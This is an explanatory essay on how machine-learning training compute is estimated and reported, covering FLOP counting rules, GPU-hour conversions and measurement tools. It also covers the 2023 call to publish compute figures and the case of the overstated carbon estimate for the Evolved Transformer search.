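# Reporting compute usage in machine-learning publications: the case for transparency and the obstacles

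## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a machine-learning model. For a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, the total can pass 10²⁵. Training compute is one of the better single predictors of how well a model will perform. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on models across a wide range of sizes, in which the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. According to the fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% if it is used efficiently.

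Ideally, authors would report how much computing their result took as one number, with a note on what it covers. Many papers omit the number, and readers then have to work it out from whatever else the authors published.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two abbreviations look alike, and authors use them interchangeably. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, uses "FLOPs" for both. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which developers count training text. Most training runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run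 achieves.

### Counting operations from the architecture

The first way to estimate training compute needs two facts about a language model: its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trained on, D. The rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

and the 6 has a simple origin. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) sets out, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs 2N per token.

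Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. At every layer, this pass computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs. The second result lets the calculation continue to the layer before. Each of these computations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore puts the ratio of backward to forward operations at two to one. That gives 4N operations per token for the backward pass and 6N for both passes together. Updating the parameters takes very few operations by comparison, because it happens once per batch, and a batch in a large run holds millions of tokens.

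Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's family, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match is so close that Meta very probably used the same rule, so it confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how many operations the chips actually performed.

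The rule leaves out attention, the step in which language models of this type compare each token with the tokens before it. The number of operations this takes depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it was small for the models they studied. It is still small at the 8,192-token sequences that Meta used for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA puts the work for one such sequence at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 9% more than 6N per token would give. But the term grows with the square of the sequence length. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that when the same model reads a million tokens at once, attention takes about five times as many operations as everything else. The omission also matters for small models at ordinary lengths. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention accounts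 for 18.8% of the operations in a model with half a billion parameters and 26.5% in one with 130 million.

N can also be counted in more than one way. Part of a language model is a lookup table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry involves no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left these "embedding" parameters out of N, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The table hardly matters for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, where it makes up about 0.5% of the model, but it is over 6% of the 8-billion-parameter version.

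The rule can give a much larger error for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention when it uses 6ND to compare open models. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 23.8 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all parameters gives a figure about 21 times as high.

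### Counting from chips and time

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The first two terms multiply to GPU-hours, which developers sometimes publish. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B version, on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Meta used up to 16,384 of these chips at once, so the hours amount to at least 78 days of continuous running. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format against which Meta reports its utilisation. Had every chip run at its peak for every one of those hours, the total would have been

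(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

No real training run reaches full utilisation, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some work does not divide evenly among thousands of processors. Dividing the operation count from the first method, 3.79 × 10²⁵, by the maximum possible in the GPU-hours used, 1.10 × 10²⁶, gives a utilisation of about 35%. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

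Downtime is probably part of the explanation. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days and reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the idle periods and the stated utilisation leaves them out, a true 38% would look like 34% or a little more. Attention may also be part of the explanation. Meta takes its definition of utilisation from Google's PaLM paper. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces that paper's formula, which adds the attention term to 6N. Adding NVIDIA's 9% raises the implied figure from 35% to nearly 38%, and also allowing for 10% downtime brings it to about 42%, inside Meta's range.

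The two Meta figures may also cover different work. The model card describes its hours as the "total GPU time required for training each model", which could include fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens of long documents, apparently in addition to the 15.6 trillion, and these would add 5% to the operation count. Any of these could account for some of the gap, but nobody outside Meta can say how much without a breakdown of the hours.

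Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* is more explicit about downtime, giving a pretraining utilisation of 21% during steady running and 18% with restarts included. Both are well below the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI's current guidelines, *Estimation*, treat as typical of large runs.

A reader who has only GPU-hours must guess the utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, guesses between 30% and 50% yield between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range is narrow enough to compare the model roughly with its rivals, but too wide to judge whether a new training method saves 20%. Someone who assumed 30% for Beam's pretraining would overestimate the compute by two thirds. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when the details allow it. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 viewpoint that urged researchers to publish their totals, gives training time and hardware alone as an example of what is "not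 an acceptable substitute".

Software tools called profilers try to measure compute directly by counting operations as a program runs, but Epoch AI found that they overcount, undercount and miss some operations altogether.

### Units and number formats

Some authors state compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Llama run took about 440,000 petaFLOP/s-days. Writers often round the unit to 10²⁰ FLOP, which inflates totals converted to FLOP by 16%.

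The multiply-add is a more serious source of error. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as a single instruction, so some authors and profilers count the pair as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they quote peak speeds, and Epoch AI uses the same convention. If a paper reports "operations" without stating its convention, its figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

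Number formats especially affect the second method, because chips compute faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Using the wrong figure doubles or halves the estimate, and the error can be larger for older chips. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one week of training on one GPU but no number format, and Epoch AI estimates that this omission could change the result by a factor of four. In its totals, Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation takes less hardware to perform.

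### What the total should include

Even an exact count of compute depends on which runs are included. The narrowest common choice is to count only the final training run, which produced the published model. Development compute includes all compute used on the project, including failed runs, tuning and comparisons. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends the final run as the main figure, but acknowledges that including the earlier experiments would be more rigorous and more difficult.

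*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives enough detail to estimate the compute used in some of Meta's individual experiments, but it gives no total for them, so readers can't estimate the compute used in the whole project. To choose the size of its largest model, Meta first trained a series of small ones, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each. The largest of these runs used about 1/3,800 as much compute as the final run. Meta also tested candidate data sets by training a half-trained 8B model on 40 billion more tokens. By the 6ND rule, each test took around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

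A similar question arises for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2N FLOP. For fine-tuning, Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples, and for many prompts it had a model write 10 to 30 answers and kept the best. Suppose the 405B model wrote 30 answers for each of 25 million examples, at the average length of 310 tokens found in Meta's fine-tuning data. That would take about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of the final run, which is small enough to ignore. Meta also used the 405B model, its largest, to improve the smaller ones, and that contribution is harder to ignore. Training the 8B version took 1.46 million GPU-hours, while training the 405B model took 30.84 million.

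Epoch AI counts the compute used to train any pretrained model that serves as a component, and it records fine-tuning compute separately. The EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of models above a compute threshold, has its own counting rules.

For Llama 3, the choice of boundary probably changed the total only modestly, because pretraining used most of the compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. At the utilisation and peak speed that Reflection reports (18% of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s), pretraining would have taken about 2.3 million GPU-hours. On these figures,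 a paper that counted only pretraining would omit roughly three quarters of the two stages' combined GPU-hours.

Pretraining may well have taken more operations than this stage, however. The model made over 100 million attempts at tasks. Writing a token takes 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. If we leave attention aside and assume that the model trained once on everything it wrote, 100 million attempts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens each for this stage to match pretraining. That is possible for long programming tasks but seems high as an average. If the attempts were shorter, the chips spent much of those four weeks at very low utilisation, which would not be surprising, because a model writes one token at a time and the hardware often waits for memory. GPU-hours and FLOP can therefore rank the two stages in opposite orders, and a reader who wants to know how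 much compute Beam took would need both figures for each stage.

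## The 2023 call to report training compute

In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI published *Please Report Your Compute*, a short opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computer scientists. They asked machine-learning researchers to state in their papers how many FLOP they had used to train their models.

The researchers checked the papers that had won awards or honourable mentions at three major conferences, ICLR 2021, AAAI-21 and NeurIPS 2021, to show that authors rarely reported training compute. None of these papers gave it in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute, but according to the researchers it generally didn't enforce this strictly and typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup.

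This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers don't say how many papers they checked or how many of those trained a model at all, and award committees also honour theory. A paper that named its chips and gave its GPU-hours would have failed the test. Still, if a reporting norm had existed, prize-winning papers would probably have followed it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers a much larger set of papers, also suggests there was no such norm. Of its 13,921 papers on language processing, 38.5% give both a GPU model and a number of GPUs. Readers would also need the training time to calculate the total compute.

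The researchers give six reasons for publishing training compute in FLOP. The figure would help others reproduce results, compare models, see who can train large systems, relate scale to performance, anticipate new capabilities, and regulate AI. For reproducing results and seeing who has access to compute, however, GPU-hours and the name of the chip would be about as useful.

### Reproducibility and access

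A group that wants to repeat an experiment needs to know whether it can afford to. If the paper gives a FLOP total, the group can estimate the running time by dividing that total by the speed it expects from its chips. A run of 10²¹ FLOP, for example, would take about 700 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates time and cost on several NVIDIA chips this way, using the utilisation Meta reported for Llama 3.1 as a guide. A group with H100s could skip the calculation if the original paper reported 700 H100-hours.

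The hours may even be a better guide than the FLOP count, because the same number of FLOP can take different amounts of time. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated an earlier study of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image models. In some of their tests, they varied the image size, number of channels and filter size together so that the FLOP count stayed constant. Run times still differed, because a chip can split work across a large image more easily than work within a large filter. The earlier study's formula to correct for this did not predict run times well on their newer chip.

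Barba Roque and Cruz's replication also tests how much a compute figure contributes to reproducibility. The original paper included its measurements but not the timing code, the software library, the library's version, or the data behind its formula. Barba Roque and Cruz had to make an assumption about each, and a FLOP total would not have supplied any of them. They also found that the paper's formula counted a multiply-add as two operations, while the accompanying code counted it as one. Reporting compute therefore helps people budget for a replication, but it is a small part of what they need.

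The argument about access starts from a worry that only a few organisations can afford to train competitive models. *Please Report Your Compute* asks authors to name their compute providers as well as the amount they used, so that others can see how access is distributed. Hardware details can show much of this without a FLOP total. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPU counts and chip speeds to study papers on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, so a small number of projects used far more than the rest.

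Reporting compute for only the final training run could make research look more accessible than it is. Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the text with the number that an author gave in a survey for 140 papers. In 46% of cases, the author gave a higher number. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs may have been used for experiments left out of the paper. A university group can't do the same research if it can afford the final run but not the experiments before it. A voluntary reporting norm also wouldn't cover companies that prefer not to publish, and those companies may well have the most compute.

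### Comparison, scaling, capabilities and regulation

The other four reasons do need a FLOP count. When a new model beats an old one, its designers may have found a better method or simply used more compute. With both totals, a reader can begin to tell which. The researchers cite a study by Erdil and Besiroglu of algorithmic progress (improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute) in image classifiers. GPU-hours would not work for this, because a newer chip can do far more computation in an hour. NVIDIA's V100, a chip from 2017, peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about an eighth of the H100's peak.

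GPU-hours can be a misleading measure of scale even within one project. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) describes models trained on brain-scan data sets of six sizes. According to the project's records, about 686 GPU-hours went to the data set of 32,414 recordings and 1,445 to the one with 2,585, perhaps because the smaller set involved more runs or less efficient ones. Ranking the two by GPU-hours would therefore reverse their order by size. The study compares its models using FLOP estimates and reports GPU-hours separately as a record of the resources it used.

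Researchers can already make rough comparisons of training compute from estimates, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, but published totals would make these comparisons more precise. When Epoch AI applied both of its estimation methods to the few models with enough published detail, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters over a decade in which training compute grew by orders of magnitude, but it matters a great deal when comparing two papers from the same year whose compute differs by 30%.

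Totals from many papers would also let researchers plot performance against compute across the whole field. Deriving a scaling law from that plot would be less reliable than *Please Report Your Compute* suggests. Kaplan and colleagues obtained their curves from their own experiments, in which they could vary compute and hold most other things fixed. Different groups use different data, architectures and tests, and the groups with the most compute may also have the best engineers. A plot of their results could show how well models of a given scale tended to perform in a given year, but not how much of that performance came from compute.

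The argument about anticipating capabilities rests on the same plot and is the weakest of the six. Researchers would extend the trend in compute, estimate what models at the next scale might be able to do, and warn safety researchers early. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities may not improve as smoothly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some abilities as "entirely absent in smaller models". If that is right, smaller models provide no trend to extend for those abilities. Algorithmic progress also lowers the compute that a given ability requires, so the plot goes out of date. A compute figure can still show that a model is larger than any before it and deserves closer testing, which is useful but much less informative than a forecast.

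Regulators need FLOP figures because lawmakers can write a compute threshold into a rule. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, but its capabilities are hard to assess until it exists. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, but warns that compute doesn't track every risk and that better algorithms could reduce how much an advanced model needs. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers thresholds based more directly on capabilities and accepts compute as a proxy for now.

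Both positions still require someone to measure training compute, but neither requires authors to publish the figure, because a regulator can ask a company for it in private. Published figures help whoever drafts a threshold work out how many existing models it would cover. Outsiders also need them to check whether a company is complying.

### FLOP or GPU-hours

*Please Report Your Compute* recommends reporting the total FLOP of the final training run, together with the number format. It doesn't explain why hardware and training time alone aren't enough, but an obvious reason is that they leave the reader to guess at the total. Epoch AI's guide compares GPU-days with "travel-days", which tell you little about distance unless you know whether the traveller walked, rode a horse or drove. Its example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI had to assume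 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation to reach a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI's engineers would have known the number format and could have measured the utilisation.

Converting FLOP into hours also requires a utilisation figure, but readers can supply one for chips they know instead of guessing how well someone else's chips ran several years ago. This is probably the best argument for reporting FLOP.

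The argument for reporting GPU-hours is that authors usually have the figure already. NCAR, a US centre for atmospheric research, charges for GPU jobs by elapsed time, according to its *Daily Bulletin*, and its users can look up their usage in an online accounting system. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, they obtained GPU-hours for 281 of 312 papers.

These records can be misleading or incomplete. The main queue of NCAR's Derecho supercomputer charges users for every GPU on the machines they reserve, including those they didn't request. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports ten training runs that shared hardware. Their durations add up to 105 hours, but they all took place within about 11 hours. If they shared one GPU throughout, adding up the durations would overstate the GPU-hours roughly ninefold. For the 2,160 runs in its main experiment, the paper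 gives only an extrapolated range of 260 to 415 GPU-hours. It gives no total for CPU core-hours because nobody recorded how many cores were active.

FLOP totals also leave out things readers care about. For instance, Chiu points out in *Position*, a call for routine carbon reporting, that they do not map to energy use. It is sensible to request both figures. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which assesses what developers disclose about their models, treats compute, hardware hours and the type and number of chips as separate items. It asks for compute to only one significant figure. This rounds Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁵ and makes most disputes about how to count attention or embeddings irrelevant.

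Publishing both FLOP and GPU-hours also lets readers check the figures. They can combine the two with the chip's peak speed to calculate utilisation, and an implausible result is a sign of a counting error.

### Whether software can do the counting

Miscounting was a real obstacle in 2023. *Please Report Your Compute* concedes that there were few standard tools for measuring compute and that those were often unreliable, and it asks the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax, the main software frameworks for machine learning, to build in automatic measurement. The evidence comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who described a set of tests in the 2021 post *How to Measure FLOP/s for Neural Networks Empirically?*

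Hobbhahn ran 13 image-classification networks on an NVIDIA P100 chip and compared several tools for counting compute. Three simple tools, fvcore, ptflops and pthflops, gave consistent counts for the forward pass but could not count the backward pass. A method based on NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler was supposed to count both, but it recorded zero for some operations and counted others more than once, in one case 16 times. Its totals also should have grown in proportion to the number of images processed at once, but did not.

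After removing the duplicates, Hobbhahn found that the backward pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass, as theory predicts. The implied utilisation was between 30% and 75% for most networks but below 4% for two, most likely because the profiler miscounted one type of layer. Hobbhahn had no earlier experience of such measurements and warned of possible beginner's mistakes. However, counting the operations in the forward pass with a simple tool and multiplying by three often gave results that agreed well with the corrected measurements. A usable method for conventional networks therefore existed two years before the call appeared.

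Hobbhahn was later asked whether profilers had improved, but he had not retested them. Counting the backward pass, at least, has become much easier. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* intercepts each operation in the forward and backward passes as a program runs, and calculates its FLOP from the sizes of the arrays involved. *RF-DETR* (2025), an object-detection paper, reports that this counter closely matched custom tools for several models. For another model, LW-DETR, the counter gave about twice the published figure, probably because that figure counted each multiply-add as one FLOP. Another tool, CalFLOPs, gave a number in between.

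PyTorch's documentation describes the counter's result as a theoretical count and warns against reading it as a measurement of the hardware. If the counter has no formula for an operation and can't break it into simpler ones, it adds zero. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) needed its own formulas for operations that PyTorch missed or modelled poorly.

Older tools have fared worse as models have changed. In *SOLAR*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran fvcore and ptflops on a suite of 270 test programs and obtained usable counts for 75% and 84% of them, respectively. Many of the gaps were zeros for element-by-element operations, which contribute very little to a language model's total, as *ForgeTrain* confirms. More seriously, fvcore failed on 19 of the 20 complete models in the suite.

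The formulas are accurate for standard language models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) checked one against Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that measures operations on the chip, and found that the totals matched, although this was a single small experiment. The formulas can be wrong for new architectures. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) examined training jobs at NVIDIA and found one, a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, with a reported utilisation of 54%. Counters built into the chips indicated 26%. The training framework had assumed that the experts worked on larger arrays than they did, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. Had the team published that count, its training compute figure would have been wrong by the same factor, but its GPU-hours would have been correct.

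The chip counters record the fraction of time the matrix-multiplication units are busy. Multiplying this fraction by the clock speed relative to its maximum gives a measured utilisation, which can replace the guess in the hardware method of estimating compute. In controlled tests on single matrix multiplications, Pedersen and colleagues came within two percentage points of the true value almost every time, after correcting for padding that the chip adds. The agreement was worse on real jobs. Correcting the framework's count for the 288-GPU job lowered the utilisation calculated from it to 18%, compared with 26% from the counters. This kind of check can reveal a threefold error, but it isn't precise enough to resolve a disagreement of 30%.

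Another of their cases concerns what counts as training compute. To save memory, software can discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass, which raises the work per step by about a third. The framework's reported utilisation of 26% excluded this repeated work. Including it gave 33%, close to the 34% from the chip counters. The 6ND rule also excludes it, so two careful authors, one using the formula and the other using hardware measurements, could publish totals for the same run that differ by about a third.

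The automatic measurement that Epoch's researchers wanted is therefore only partly available. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), PyTorch's own profiler still records timings without access to the chip's counters. Authors can get a good theoretical count for a conventional model with a few lines of code, but they have to check the formulas by hand for unusual models, whose compute is also the hardest for outsiders to estimate.

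### The call for accounting standards

CSET had already called for standard practices for tracking compute, though it addressed companies, governments and standards bodies more than authors. It compared the problem to financial accounting, where a company can hold money at several banks and combine everything in one set of books because the banks all follow common rules. Large AI developers and cloud providers each track compute in their own way, so nobody can easily add up or audit the results. CSET wanted bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, to bring companies together and agree on a method.

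The comparison is limited because financial accounts have a common currency, and CSET doesn't choose a common unit for compute. But CSET does identify a gap in the request to authors. If people count different things, readers can't safely compare the FLOP figures they publish. CSET also observes that developers who report on their final training run usually leave out earlier runs. Epoch's researchers chose the same boundary for their main figure.

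Later proposals have not settled which compute a report should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends an itemised report of all the compute a project uses, excluding compute that went into existing open resources. A team that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B would then report only the compute it used itself, whereas under Epoch AI's rule, which also counts the compute used to pretrain the model, it would report more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

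## A carbon estimate made without the authors' figures

An estimate of a model's carbon emissions usually starts from an estimate of its compute, so when a paper leaves out details about its compute, both estimates can be wrong. The best-known example concerns the Evolved Transformer, a translation model that the Google researchers So, Le and Liang published in 2019. They found the model's design through an automated search that trained thousands of candidates, and their paper did not report the search's emissions.

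Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the neural architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also covers other greenhouse gases. An average car emits about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search seemed to have emitted as much as five cars. In 2021, a team with access to Google's records estimated the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes.

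### The 2019 estimate

The search that So and colleagues reported covered 15,000 candidate designs and took 979 million training steps. In each step, a model processes one batch of text and adjusts its parameters. The number of steps alone doesn't determine the compute, because a step takes more operations when the model or batch is larger.

To convert steps into hours, Strubell and colleagues used the training speed of the original Transformer, the 2017 design that the search set out to improve. Its larger version, Transformer Big, needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 chips. At that speed, the search would have taken

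(979,000,000 ÷ 300,000) × 84 hours ≈ 274,120 hours on eight P100s

To estimate the power, they trained models for up to a day each and sampled how much electricity the GPU, processor and memory drew. This gave 1,515 watts for a machine with eight P100s. They multiplied by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overhead, which was the average for data centres worldwide, and by 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, the average for US electricity:

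274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 lb/kWh ≈ 626,000 lb

Strubell and colleagues' results table has a second row for the same search on the TPU v2, the Google chip that So and colleagues actually used. So and colleagues reported that their base model took 10 hours for 300,000 steps on one TPU v2, which implies about 32,600 TPU-hours for the search. Google later reported almost exactly the same figure. But Strubell and colleagues left the emissions in this row blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw.

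Google later measured 208 watts. With that number and the same averages for overhead and electricity, the second row would have shown about 10,200 pounds, or 8% of a car's lifetime emissions.

The paper's headline cost for the search, $150,000, does match the TPU row. The GPU row gives $0.9 million to $3.2 million. The cost and carbon figures people quoted from the paper therefore describe different amounts of computing.

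### Google's correction

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used Google's internal data to recalculate the emissions. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included all three Evolved Transformer authors.

The main error was overestimating the work in each step. So and colleagues had saved compute by searching on a small version of the task and scaling up only the best designs. They used the configuration of Transformer Base, the smaller version of the original model. Transformer Big takes 2.33 times as much machine time per step. They also used batches of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, so one chip could do the work for which Strubell and colleagues had allowed eight. Together, these differences inflated the estimate by a factor of 2.33 × 8 ≈ 18.7. Correcting for them alone reduces it from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

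The rest of the gap comes from the chips and the data centre:

| What differed | 2019 estimate | Actual search | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer Big | Transformer Base | × 2.33 |
| Batch | 32,768 tokens on eight chips | 4,096 tokens on one chip | × 8 |
| Energy for the same work | P100 | TPU v2 | × 3.28 |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | × 1.44 |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | × 1.00 |

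2.33 × 8 × 3.28 × 1.44 × 1.00 ≈ 88

The energy factor is 3.28 because the TPU v2 did the work about 3.6 times as fast as a P100 but drew 10% more power.

Calling the whole factor of 88 an error is a little harsh. The first two rows come from a mistake about what Google had run. The other three, which multiply to about 4.7, exist because Strubell and colleagues openly based their estimate on common chips and average data centres. Patterson and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe the energy estimate as 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and the emissions estimate as 88 times too high for Google.

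Outsiders can check the 18.7 figure, because the model and batch sizes are in the Evolved Transformer paper and the training speeds are in the original Transformer paper. They have to trust Google on the TPU's power draw and the electricity supply of its Georgia data centre that month. However, the result doesn't depend on credit for clean-energy purchases, since Google's emissions figure for that electricity was the same whether or not those purchases were counted.

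One of the original inputs was probably too low. Strubell and colleagues used 189 watts per P100, while Google measured 296 watts, counting everything in the rack, when it trained Transformer Big. Using Google's number would have raised the 2019 estimate by more than half.

### How the comparison spread

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, traces the comparison's spread to a tweet by one of the 2019 paper's authors that included the table with the car figure. MIT Technology Review and Forbes reported the figure, and many readers took it as the footprint of training any AI model. The same table gave 192 pounds for training Transformer Big once, about 1/3,300 of the figure for the search.

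A search also differs from a training run in that other developers can reuse the design it finds. Google later used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena. Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted.

Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption in April 2025. Despite the correction, 9% still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars. By then that figure was far too low for the largest models. Meta reports emissions of 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3.1 family, 40 times the 2019 estimate.

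### What a published figure would have prevented

A FLOP total in the Evolved Transformer paper would have exposed the larger error. Patterson and colleagues put the search at 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 2019 assumptions imply about 5.3 × 10²², or 18 times as much, since one run of Transformer Big takes 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the search had as many steps as 3,263 such runs. But the carbon estimate could still have been nearly five times too high, because a FLOP total doesn't include information about chips or data centres.

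GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much a published total narrows the range. OpenAI had published 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and it privately gave Patterson and colleagues the speed its chips achieved (24.6 trillion FLOP/s), their power draw (330 watts) and the data-centre overhead (1.10). The total takes 3.55 million GPU-hours at that speed, so the energy was

3.55 million hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 MWh

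At the US average carbon intensity for electricity, this comes to 552 tonnes. The speed corresponds to a utilisation of about 20%. An outsider who assumed 30% would have underestimated the energy by a third, which is tolerable compared with an error of a factor of 18.7.

Strubell and colleagues might have caught their mistake, because their table lists 67 times as many chip-hours for the search on P100s as on TPU v2s, although the TPU v2's peak speed is only 2.4 times the P100's. Still, Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections of the Evolved Transformer paper. Information about other models was no easier to find. Strubell and colleagues got training details for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, from its authors on Reddit.

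Google had all the missing figures in 2019 and published them almost two years later, after a widely quoted estimate had made one of its projects look wasteful. A company has much less reason to correct an estimate that is too low, so outsiders can't rely on companies to correct their estimates. Patterson and colleagues accepted that the problem lay partly in how researchers report their work. They recommended that papers on compute-intensive models report energy use, emissions, training time and the number of processors, and said they were working to be more transparent themselves.

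The best-supported figures in the 2019 paper come from one of Strubell's own projects. Its logs recorded 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, totaling about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training a single model took 120 GPU-hours, so development used about 2,000 times as much compute as one run. Patterson and colleagues hoped that researchers might find rules of thumb for estimating a project's total compute from its final run, and they cite a Google project in which exploration took about as much compute as the final training. No single rule is likely to work when the ratios are as far apart as 1 and 2,000.

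### Measuring energy during training

Most papers at the time would have left an outsider with similar gaps. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, drew a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019:

| Information in the paper | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 46 |
| Run time | 45 |
| Some measure of compute | 17 |
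| Energy | 1 |
| Carbon emissions | 0 |

Even the 17 overstates how many reported training compute, because the category includes parameter counts and the operations in a single forward pass.

Henderson and colleagues suspected that authors left out energy use partly because it was awkward to collect, so they built a tool, experiment-impact-tracker, to collect it automatically. The tool reads the power draw of the GPUs, CPUs and memory while an experiment runs. It scales up the total to account for data-centre overhead, multiplies it by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour, and writes the results into a standard appendix. For their own paper, it gave 24.3 kilowatt-hours and 8.0 kilograms of CO2 equivalent.

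This removes most of the guesswork about power and utilisation, but only if the researchers run the tool at the time. The tool also covered only hardware whose power readings software could access, in practice GPUs, processors and memory, so it would not have measured Google's search on TPUs.

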